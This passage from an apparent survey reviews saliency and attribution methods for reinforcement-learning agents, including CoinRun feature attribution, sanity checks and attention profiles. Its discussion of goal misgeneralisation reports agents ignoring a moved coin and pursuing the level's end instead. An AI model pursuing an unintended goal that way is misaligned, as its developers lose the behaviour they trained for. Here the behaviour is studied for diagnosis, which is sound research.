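The full SGQN result is harder to attribute to the photographs, because SODA combined with another method that uses them averaged only 401 on the hard test. A useful control would replace the saliency masks with masks that outline the moving figure. If those worked as well, the gains would show that agents benefit from ignoring the background, not that guided backpropagation had found what the agents relied on.

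SGQN could make some kinds of cue reliance worse. If an agent's saliency map in Sonic marked the scoreboard, the mask would keep the scoreboard and the consistency loss would strengthen the agent's dependence on it. Agents were less likely to learn this dependence in the control tasks because the scenery was fixed. SGQN also failed in one of three recoloured scenes in a task where a robot arm had to put a peg in a box. It scored −72 in that scene, compared with 17 for SODA, but did best in the other two.

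### Attribution to hidden features in CoinRun

CoinRun allows a closer comparison of saliency maps and memorisation because it can generate any number of levels. The player dodges enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the far right. Song and colleagues trained 16 large networks on 100 levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new levels.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a feedforward PPO agent on an unlimited supply of CoinRun levels until it failed only about one in 200. They then explained its value estimate, which in CoinRun is roughly the probability of reaching the coin.

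Their method applies integrated gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Let A(x) be the activations of the third of the network's five convolutional layers for screen x, and let F be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a value:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(t A(x)) dt

The baseline here is a layer with every activation at zero. Positive attributions raise the estimate, and negative ones lower it.

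The layer has 32 channels, too many to follow by eye, so Hilton and colleagues reduced them to a few features by finding combinations of channels whose attributions tend to occur together. They labelled each feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, for example, and others to buzzsaws or enemies moving left. Each feature has its own colour on the finished map.

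The attribution also indicates what the network took an object to be. At one point, the agent's value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The attribution traced this jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which the network had mistaken for a coin. A pixel map might have highlighted the same shape, but it would not have shown that the network mistook it for a coin.

### Varying the number of training levels

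Hilton and colleagues then trained two agents on each of seven fixed sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 100,000 levels. For each agent, two researchers separately judged how many of eight features were interpretable. The researchers considered whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The figures below are averages of the published results.

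| Training levels | Training levels completed | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

An agent's training score barely predicts how it will do on new levels, but saliency maps give some indication. When the agent was trained on 100 levels, the features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the value estimate rose smoothly through each level. Hilton and colleagues think the agent had memorised how many steps remained. It could have used the background to keep track of them, much as in Sonic.

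This is stronger evidence than a single map, because it covers 14 agents whose generalisation Hilton and colleagues measured separately. But the relationship is rough. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, the share of unseen levels completed rose by 11 percentage points, while the share of interpretable features fell slightly. The maps distinguished agents that generalised well from those that did not, but they did not rank the weaker agents by how well they generalised.

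The judgements were also subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues report that the researchers could partly guess how many levels an agent was trained on from the smoothness of the value estimate, and that they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear.

That smooth rise in the value estimate is a possible sign of memorisation, and a graph is enough to show it. Testing the agent on new levels is more reliable. The saliency maps are mainly useful for showing what a memorising agent might be relying on, such as a particular background object.

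### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues propose a *diversity hypothesis* to explain the trend. Under this hypothesis, interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. Without that diversity, a network can do well using features that work only in the situations it was trained on, and these features may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

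Besides the trend in the table, they point out that the readable features were in the layer that detects objects, and CoinRun randomises how objects are arranged. The game has only a few visual patterns and simple rules, which it does not randomise in the same way. Features in the earlier layers seemed to be memorised colour patterns, and those in the later layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

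Hilton and colleagues tried to generate images that would strongly activate chosen neurons, but got only clouds of colour. They extended the hypothesis to this problem, expecting more visual variety in training to help, so they retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork and added noise to the images. The results did not improve. They suggest that visual variety may matter only if the task requires the agent to deal with it, and they describe the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

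If the hypothesis is right, an unreadable saliency map may be a warning sign of memorisation. But saliency methods would also work worst on the agents that developers most need to diagnose. An Atari agent that trains on a single level could have features that are both memorised and hard to recognise in a map.

### Removing the buzzsaw feature

Hilton and colleagues also checked some of their labels by changing the network. If the buzzsaw feature really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them and leave its other abilities intact. They represented the feature as a direction v in the space of the layer's 32 channels, then changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored that direction. The operation multiplies those weights by the matrix

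P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of any activation that lies along v and keeps the rest. They did the same for enemies moving left and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure:

| Agent | Hit a buzzsaw | Hit an enemy moving left | Hit an enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
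| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. (The rise in collisions with enemies moving right is less surprising given that enemies can change direction.) Although the attribution had explained only the value estimate, the edit could change the agent's behaviour because the policy and the value estimate share the same convolutional layers.

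The last row shows that the agent must have other ways to detect buzzsaws besides this feature. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, while removing the feature raised it by about 12, or 39% as much. An attribution map can therefore label a feature correctly but not fully explain how the agent responds to an object.

### Moving the coin

Hilton and colleagues' maps show the coin raising the value estimate, which seems natural for an agent whose only reward is the coin. This effect is harder to interpret because the coin is at the far right of every level in the original game, so an agent can collect it just by running to the end.

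In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end, then tested them with the coin placed randomly. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. It is a form of cue reliance, with the end of the level as the cue.

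An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this behaviour, reports that a standard trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the small difference may arise only because the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

Tests on unseen levels would not have revealed the problem, because the usual generator always puts the coin at the end. The agent that Hilton and colleagues published, which had generalised almost perfectly to new levels, also runs past the coin when it is somewhere else. (The moved-coin levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may have affected it.)

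The map may still have been right about the coin. A long wall also appears at the end of every level, so the network can divide the credit between coin and wall in many ways. Hilton and colleagues give the first two rows below as examples for a value estimate that should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, and the third row is another possibility.

| Effect of the coin | Effect of the wall | Total in ordinary levels | Coin on its own |
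|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The three networks give identical estimates as long as the coin stays next to the wall. An accurate attribution map would distinguish them, but even if it highlighted the coin, that would not show that the agent had learned to seek it.

Langosco and colleagues measured how their own agent's critic responded to 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Their gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They note that the maps alone don't rule out the coin being somewhat important to the critic.

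The critic's maps were also misleading about the actor. They suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

A general tendency to move right may be hard to see in a saliency map of the actor. If the network favours "right" on every screen unless there is an obstacle, no particular object causes that preference. The map could highlight enemies and buzzsaws, as it would for an agent heading for the coin, without showing where the agent was going.

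Changing the training levels was much more effective. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of them, agents went past it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

Agents trained with and without randomly placed coins could also be used to test saliency methods, like the overfit and control agents in the hint experiment. Both kinds collect the coin in ordinary levels, but researchers already know how each behaves when the coin is moved. They could draw saliency maps for both in ordinary levels and ask viewers, without telling them how each agent was trained, to predict which one will run past the coin when it is moved.

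## Whether the maps reflect what the network has learned

Asking viewers to predict which CoinRun agent will run past the coin makes sense only if the saliency maps depend on what each agent has learned. A map can look convincing even when it doesn't depend on this, since software that outlines objects would also mark the ball, the paddle and the enemies on an Atari screen. Guided backpropagation is a particular concern because it failed a well-known test on image classifiers, and it supplied most of the evidence for a narrow habit in Seaquest.

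### The weight randomisation test

The test comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It destroys what a network has learned, one layer at a time, and checks whether the map changes:

1. Draw a saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random ones and redraw the map for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, redraw the map, and continue until no learned weights are left.
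4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If the map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomised, it cannot be showing what the network learned. A second version of the test randomises only one layer, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in several ways, including the rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without their signs. They used a large classifier trained on photographs and smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same, even when the whole network was random.

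The integrated gradients map for one photograph still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which copies the image into the map. This effect is strongest when most of the input is zero, so it could be strong in Atari games with black backgrounds. A common form of LRP has the same weakness because, in a ReLU network without bias terms, it equals the gradient times the input.

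### Networks forced to memorise

A second test in the same paper is closer to the problem of memorised policies. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising, and the trained networks did no better than guessing on new images.

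They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation and integrated gradients maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could have mistaken them for maps of a network that had learned to read digits.

The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the maze experiment by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, in which agents had to memorise randomly reversed rewards. Comparing saliency maps for those agents with maps for agents trained on the normal rewards would show which methods produce different maps for the two groups. The mazes would be a cleaner test than most Atari games because the researchers know which agents had no rule to learn.

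### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains how a random network can produce a clear picture. It starts with a single convolutional layer of N random filters, followed by a ReLU and an output layer. A filter w is active on an image patch y only if w · y is positive. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters, each with a positive or zero weight because the method blocks negative signals.

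The active filters are not a random sample, because each of them resembles the patch at least slightly. If the filter weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation c, and inactive filters count as zero, the average is:

E[ w × 1(w · y > 0) ] = (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖

The active filters point, on average, in the direction of the patch, so the sum over many of them is a copy of the patch. Putting the patches together recovers the image, whatever the output. The plain gradient gives the active filters negative weights as often as positive ones, so the copies cancel and leave noise.

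Training changes this only partly. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and stay inactive on other patches, so the map shows a filtered version of the image. Nie and colleagues found that guided maps from VGG-16, a trained classifier, barely changed when computed for a different class. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed.

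They then restored VGG-16's trained weights from the bottom up, leaving the later layers random. Each restored group of convolutional layers removed more of the background from the guided map, but restoring the fully connected layers after them made almost no difference. This is a problem for diagnosing agents, because an agent's fully connected layers turn the detected objects into a choice of action.

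### The dispute over agents

Rosynski and colleagues claim that these findings do not seem to apply to deep reinforcement learning. They observed that guided maps became clearer with training and differed between agents, and that the maps of well-trained agents had strong positive values on objects and strong negative values around them. They did not run a randomisation test.

Their hypothesis is that training produces something like a Laplacian filter, a standard edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

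| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

The result is zero on a uniform area, while a single bright pixel gives 4 at the pixel and −1 at each neighbour. Rosynski and colleagues suggest that the agent's version picks out whole objects, such as fish, instead of edges.

An ordinary Laplacian filter applied to a Breakout screen would also put a positive value on a one-pixel ball and negative values around it, with no network involved. This pattern alone cannot show that a saliency map reflects learning.

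The sharpening is also weak evidence against image recovery, because Nie and colleagues' account predicts that guided maps will change as the convolutional filters learn which patches to let through. It also predicts that agents with different filters will have different maps. These observations show that the maps depend on the weights to some extent, which rules out a pure edge detector, but the maps could still be insensitive to how the agent chooses its actions.

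Other results in the same study support the claim better. In the Seaquest maps, fish at the submarine's depth were much brighter than fish at other depths. The convolutional layers process similar fish in much the same way at any depth, so the difference in brightness probably comes from the fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position. If guided backpropagation were only recovering the image, the fish should have been about equally bright.

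The value and advantage streams also gave different maps of the same screen, whereas in VGG-16 the choice of output had hardly any effect.

If guided maps recover the image, a network that is still close to random, such as the one saved after 325 episodes, should produce a clear guided map and a noisy plain gradient map. Rosynski and colleagues saw little difference between the two.

One reason may be the size of the network, because the image recovery theorem needs many filters relative to the number of inputs each one reads. Nie and colleagues used 256 filters in their small network, each reading 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 inputs. The first layer of the standard Atari network has 32 filters, each reading 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 inputs, so it has about 14 times fewer filters per input. Any copy of the screen should therefore be much noisier.

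However, a random network could still mark the right places in a game with a black background. On a completely black patch, a filter with no bias outputs zero, its ReLU stays off, and the map is blank, so any signal has to be near an object.

A randomisation test could settle much of this for the Seaquest agents. Researchers would randomise the weights of the fully connected layers several times and redraw the map each time. If the fish at other depths were still consistently faint, their faintness would not be evidence of what the agent had learned about depth. If the pattern disappeared, the map would at least depend on the layers that matter for the narrow-habit diagnosis.

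### Testing perturbation maps on four Atari agents

Huber and colleagues did run the weight randomisation test on agents, but for methods that alter the screen. They trained a DQN agent on each of Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and tested five methods on 1,000 states per game:

- *Occlusion sensitivity* covers one square patch at a time with a single colour.
- *Noise sensitivity* is the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.
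- *SARFA* scores how specifically a change affects the chosen action.
- *RISE* covers many random parts of the screen at once and averages the results.
- *LIME* divides the screen into regions, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the agent's responses. Huber and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the screen.

The occlusion, SARFA and RISE maps changed clearly as the layers lost their learned weights. Huber and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of the best gradient methods in the original study. LIME did well on two similarity measures and badly on a third, which compares the directions of edges. They attribute the poor result to the borders between LIME's regions, which stay in the same places whatever the network has learned.

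Noise sensitivity was the main exception, because its maps depend little on the output layer unless the method scores only the chosen action. Replacing the blur with black circles did not fix this, so the problem was how the method combines the changes across all the actions.

This is a reason for caution about more detailed interpretations of blur maps, such as whether an object affected the choice between two moves. It does not invalidate the hint-pixel experiment, which informally tested whether the maps depend on learning by comparing the overfit agent's maps with the control agent's.

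The same paper says that Huber and others had earlier run the test on one of the methods that modify propagation rules, a family that includes LRP. It mentions no such test of guided backpropagation in an agent, so it remains unclear whether the image-classifier result also holds for agents.

### Uncovering the screen in order of saliency

A map that passes the randomisation test may still mark the wrong pixels, so Huber and colleagues also used an *insertion metric*. They covered the whole screen, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. At each step, they recorded the agent's output for the action it had chosen on the full screen. If the map marks the pixels that matter, the output should recover quickly and the area under its curve should be large.

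The Q-value and the advantage were measured separately. The table gives the average area for the advantage when the covered pixels were black. A higher area is better. The last row is for maps made of random numbers.

| Method | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion sensitivity | 1.23 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
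| SARFA | 1.70 | 0.53 | 1.22 | 0.59 |
| RISE | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| LIME (SLIC regions) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Random map | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

SARFA was best in three of the four games. The blur maps beat the random ones only slightly, by the smallest margin in Frostbite. Black occlusion did much better for the Q-value, with 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man compared with 0.53 for a random map.

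However, the ranking depends heavily on what covers the screen. When random noise replaced black, a random map beat every method on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. In Ms. Pac-Man, switching SARFA's own perturbation from black to blur raised its score from −0.74 to 1.12 when noise covered the screen, but lowered it from 1.70 to 0.23 when black did. A map therefore scores higher partly because it uses the same kind of covering as the test. Black is probably the more relevant choice for games with black backgrounds, because blacking out an enemy resembles removing it, while random noise doesn't resemble anything in the game.

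The split between Q-values and advantages also matters for cue reliance. In the maps Huber and colleagues looked at, every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the score display, and SARFA never did. They take this as an example of the split, since the score is a good indicator of the state's value.

### Criticisms of the randomisation test

The test's result can depend on the images. A photograph of a single bird has only one obvious thing to mark, so maps from trained and random networks may look alike even if the method works. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. The trained network's maps marked the relevant object, while maps from a random network also marked the irrelevant ones. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, and the paper concludes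 that the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

Atari screens have many objects, so they are more like these images than like the bird. This gives some support to Rosynski and colleagues. But in most games nearly every object matters, so a map that marks them all would look right for both trained and random networks. A fair test needs an object the agent has no reason to use, such as the randomly lit hint pixels on the control agents' screens.

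The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Integrated gradients pass the test if the comparison includes the signs of the attributions, but look doubtful if it ignores them, and LIME's poor result came from a single measure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also warns that results can depend on how the new weights are drawn, although Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two different distributions. The 2021 paper's image tests match the original study in one respect, since all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation.

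### A theorem about integrated gradients and Shapley values

Some methods that seem mathematically well founded have a different kind of limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

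An example with one input shows the problem. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness forces the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The three functions below run in straight lines between the points given, and the first and third stay level just beyond 1:

| Output at 0, 0.5 and 1 | Score | Effect of slightly lowering the input from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | None |
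| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | The output rises |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | None |

The first two functions have the same score but respond differently to a small change. The first and third respond in the same way but have different scores. The network may therefore still use a feature that scores zero, and a small change to a feature with a high score may not matter.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a tester wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes when a feature moves within a certain range, such as "it stays the same" and "it rises". The tester sees only the feature's scores. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly accepting the second, each taken for the least favourable network. For any complete and linear method:

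specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The result depends on two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range in question, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. The family of possible networks must also be rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour within the range with linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The result also extends to groups of features, such as all the pixels in a scoreboard.

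The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues show can answer such questions if the change is small enough. It also does not cover guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM or blur maps, because their scores do not have to add up to a particular total, but falling outside the theorem does not make them reliable. LRP is not complete in this sense in an ordinary agent, because part of the total can go to constant terms. The Shapley values that Beechey and colleagues use for agents can give credit to a feature the network ignores, which breaks linearity, so the theorem does not directly apply to them either.

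The guarantee has to hold for every network in the family, but training may never produce the networks that violate it. To see whether the problem is common in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance at identifying whether the output was sensitive to a feature, or whether raising the feature would raise the output. On images, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also performed close to chance. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range, whereas a researcher studying an agent usually wants to know what happens when a whole object moves or disappears. The poor results on images may therefore not carry over to that question.

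The attribution maps for CoinRun use integrated gradients on a hidden layer, so the concern raised by the theorem applies to them in principle. However, Hilton and colleagues also checked some of their labels by removing features from the network.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the network many times to answer it. For the Amidar agent, this could mean drawing different scores on the same screen, running the network once for each, and recording how the action probabilities change. The results would show directly whether the displayed score affects the action on that screen.

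### When the tester does not know the cue

Repeated runs work only if the tester knows what to change. Adebayo and colleagues studied whether explanations help when the tester has no particular cue in mind, using image classifiers with planted cues such as hospital tags on X-rays. They tried saliency maps, tests for concepts that a person names, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They judged all three ineffective for unknown cues, especially those that are hard to see.

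This conclusion only partly applies to agents. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in Sonic, which nobody had planted and which have no obvious use in play. But they did not reveal the agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle in Pong, even though the paddle was clearly visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* gets its more encouraging result by comparing explanations from networks that rely on a cue with explanations from networks that do not. A developer with a single trained agent cannot make this comparison. They could train a second agent with part of the screen covered, but they would first have to suspect that part. Covering each region in turn would not require a prior suspicion, but it would take a full training run for each region.

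## Measuring saliency on objects throughout training

Saliency maps are more informative about a cue when researchers can compare agents that rely on it with agents that do not. But comparing dozens of agents by eye is slow, and viewers can easily see what they expect to see. Beylier and colleagues instead add up the saliency on each object in the scene at intervals throughout training, and test whether the agents' behaviour matches. They call these measurements attention profiles, although "attention" here means saliency. Their paper came out in November 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

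### Earlier measurements

Researchers had followed saliency through training before, mostly by eye. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* compares saliency maps from a few networks saved during training and suggests, for example, that half-trained Space Invaders agents fire without aiming.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) trained six DQN agents on Breakout, saved each one at 200 points during training and gave every saved network the same frames. For each object, they divided its share of the LRP relevance by its share of the screen. The ball gained relevance first and the paddle soon after. Relevance on the tunnels at the sides of the wall began to rise after about 40 of the 200 training periods and levelled off around the 80th. When they repeated the measurement with gradient maps, it did not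 detect the tunnels at all.

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared perturbation maps from PPO agents with a model of where expert players look. Across six Atari games, the average correlation between the two rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards, along with the agents' scores. That even untrained networks showed some correlation adds to the doubt about the maps Rosynski and colleagues produced from agents early in training.

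A more human-like saliency map is not evidence of a responsive policy either, especially because Guo and colleagues used a version of the games without sticky actions.

### How an attention profile works

Beylier and colleagues first label the objects in 50 frames in which every object is present and none overlap. They use the same frames throughout training and for all the agents they compare.

For each frame, they apply LRP twice. The first pass goes from the network's output to its last hidden layer and gives each unit k a relevance Rₖ. They keep the most relevant units, which together account for 90% of the total. The second pass starts from each of these units in turn, with a relevance of 1, and continues to the pixels. Adding up the relevance on the pixels of object o gives Rₖ(o). The object's score is then:

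h(o) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ × Rₖ(o)

Here is an invented example with one frame and two units:

| | Rₖ | Ball | Paddle | Bricks | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unit B | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Score h(o) | | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The ball's score is 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 3.4. Profiles normally leave out the background, so the ball would get 42.5% of the saliency, the paddle 20% and the bricks 37.5%.

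Because the method sums relevance over an object's pixels, it favours large objects. A wall of 1,000 pixels with a relevance of 0.001 each would score 1, while a ball of two pixels with 0.1 each would score 0.2, even though each of the ball's pixels is 100 times more relevant. An earlier paper from the same group, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), avoided this by averaging over an object's pixels, leaving out those with zero relevance. In the newer work, doubling the ball's size in Pong raised its saliency before the agent had learned anything.

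A profile is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent depends more on the bricks or the ball. It is better for comparing how much two agents depend on the bricks, because the bricks are the same size for both.

### Recoloured bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that estimates the spread of possible future rewards as well as their average. All the agents had the same convolutional layers. Early in training, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved, saliency moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle. Later, saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents shifted back towards the bricks.

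To test whether this mattered, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the change in reward as a share of normal reward. The figures below are approximate:

| Algorithm | Final score | Saliency on bricks | Change in reward with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 | 60% | Close to −100% |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | Close to −100% |
| A2C | 400 | 20% | None |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | None |

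QR-DQN, A2C and PPO reached similar scores, so the score alone would not have shown which agents were vulnerable. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any agent, so the damage did not come simply from the number of pixels changed.

Some of the difference in saliency may arise because LRP was explaining different kinds of output. DQN and QR-DQN output Q-values, which should depend on the remaining bricks as a source of future reward, even if the bricks don't affect the choice of action. The actor in A2C or PPO only has to choose a move. But the fall in reward shows that the bricks did affect how the DQN and QR-DQN agents played.

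The revised paper adds a comparison that avoids this problem because all the agents output Q-values, so a change in saliency cannot come from explaining a different kind of output. DQN and QR-DQN learn by repeatedly sampling a replay buffer, which stores past experience. Beylier and colleagues varied the buffer's size from 100 to 1 million steps. With larger buffers, saliency on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, at a similar level of performance. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and there were only three agents for each setting. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already seen that DQN agents with a small buffer put less relevance on the tunnels.

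Low saliency on the bricks does not mean that A2C and PPO agents are robust in general. Most of their saliency fell on other objects, and the researchers did not test them with a recoloured ball or paddle.

The recolouring test shows that the DQN agents depended on how the bricks looked, but not that they had memorised a sequence of actions or a response to each arrangement of bricks. An agent that normally detects the gaps in the wall and aims at them might still fail the test because its filters respond only to bricks of a certain brightness. One figure caption also calls the change "brick occlusion", so the new colour may have hidden the bricks, removing information that a responsive player would use. Researchers could test for a lookup policy by keeping the normal colours and rearranging the bricks into patterns that the agent had not seen in training.

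### Two balls in custom Pong

The researchers compared algorithms in Breakout. In their own version of Pong, they used only A2C and varied what earned reward. They randomised the ball's initial direction to stop agents memorising action sequences.

| Version | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Where most ball saliency fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Scores as in normal Pong | Absent | Ball 1 |
| Distractor | Scores as in normal Pong | Earns nothing | Ball 1, with some on ball 2 |
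| Dual | Scores as in normal Pong | +1 for a hit, −1 for a miss | Ball 2 |

In all three versions, saliency was highest on the displayed scores at first, then on the balls, then on the opponent's paddle, and finally on the agent's own paddle, at about the time performance improved.

Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials of choosing between the balls. Both balls reached the agent's side at the same time, further apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent could hit only one. The agents mostly hit the ball with more saliency. Distractor agents sometimes went for ball 2, which fits the saliency that remained on it. Hitting ball 2 earned nothing and meant missing the rewarded ball.

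The difference between versions is weaker evidence for the profiles than it looks, because we would expect Distractor agents to prefer ball 1 from the reward rules alone, and both saliency and behaviour could follow from those rules. A stricter test would be whether, among agents trained on the same version, those with more saliency on ball 2 also hit it more often. The most informative result is the Distractor agents' remaining interest in ball 2, which the reward rules don't explain.

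The main text also reports that swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences. According to the appendix, the researchers trained new agents with the colours swapped, and these agents' saliency profiles kept the same pattern. The appendix does not report repeating the choice test, so the evidence is about saliency, not which ball the agents hit.

The swap also made little difference to what the agents saw. One ball was light grey and the other yellow, but the software converted every frame to greyscale. With the standard conversion, their brightness would be 236 and about 226 on a scale from 0 to 255. The agents probably had to tell the balls apart mainly by how they moved or by other cues, such as the opponent's paddle, which the game always kept level with ball 1.

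*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) offers a later parallel in driving. It compared agents trained with a complete reward function to agents trained with a minimal one. In several scenarios, attention rose with risk for one kind of agent and fell for the other.

### Fixed and moving buttons

The third study is the most relevant to memorisation. A PPO agent controls a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A display shows a colour, and the agent has four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matches it. The agent receives images and proprioception, which is information about the arm itself, such as joint angles and forces.

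More of the agents' saliency fell on proprioception than on vision. Because the buttons never moved, an agent could read the colour on the display and then move its arm to a learned position without locating the button. Beylier and colleagues compare this to muscle memory. Vision had the larger share in another task, where the arm used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car and the agent had to see where the car was.

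They then trained agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. After 50 million steps, they compared ten of these agents with ten trained on fixed buttons. Saliency on the buttons was 1.31 standard deviations higher in the moving-button agents (p = 0.009, reported as d = −1.31). However, their average score was −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the fixed-button agents.

Beylier and colleagues suggest that the fixed-button agents may have overfitted to a redundant cue. They also say that relying on proprioception is not necessarily bad, though it may fail if proprioceptive information becomes unreliable. If the buttons will always be in the same place, learning where they are is efficient.

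These agents also had to respond to the display, so they were not replaying one fixed action sequence. They may have learned a small lookup policy with one reach for each colour. Low saliency on the buttons is more relevant to this possibility than heavy use of proprioception, which is not evidence on its own because an agent that looks for the button also needs to know where its arm is.

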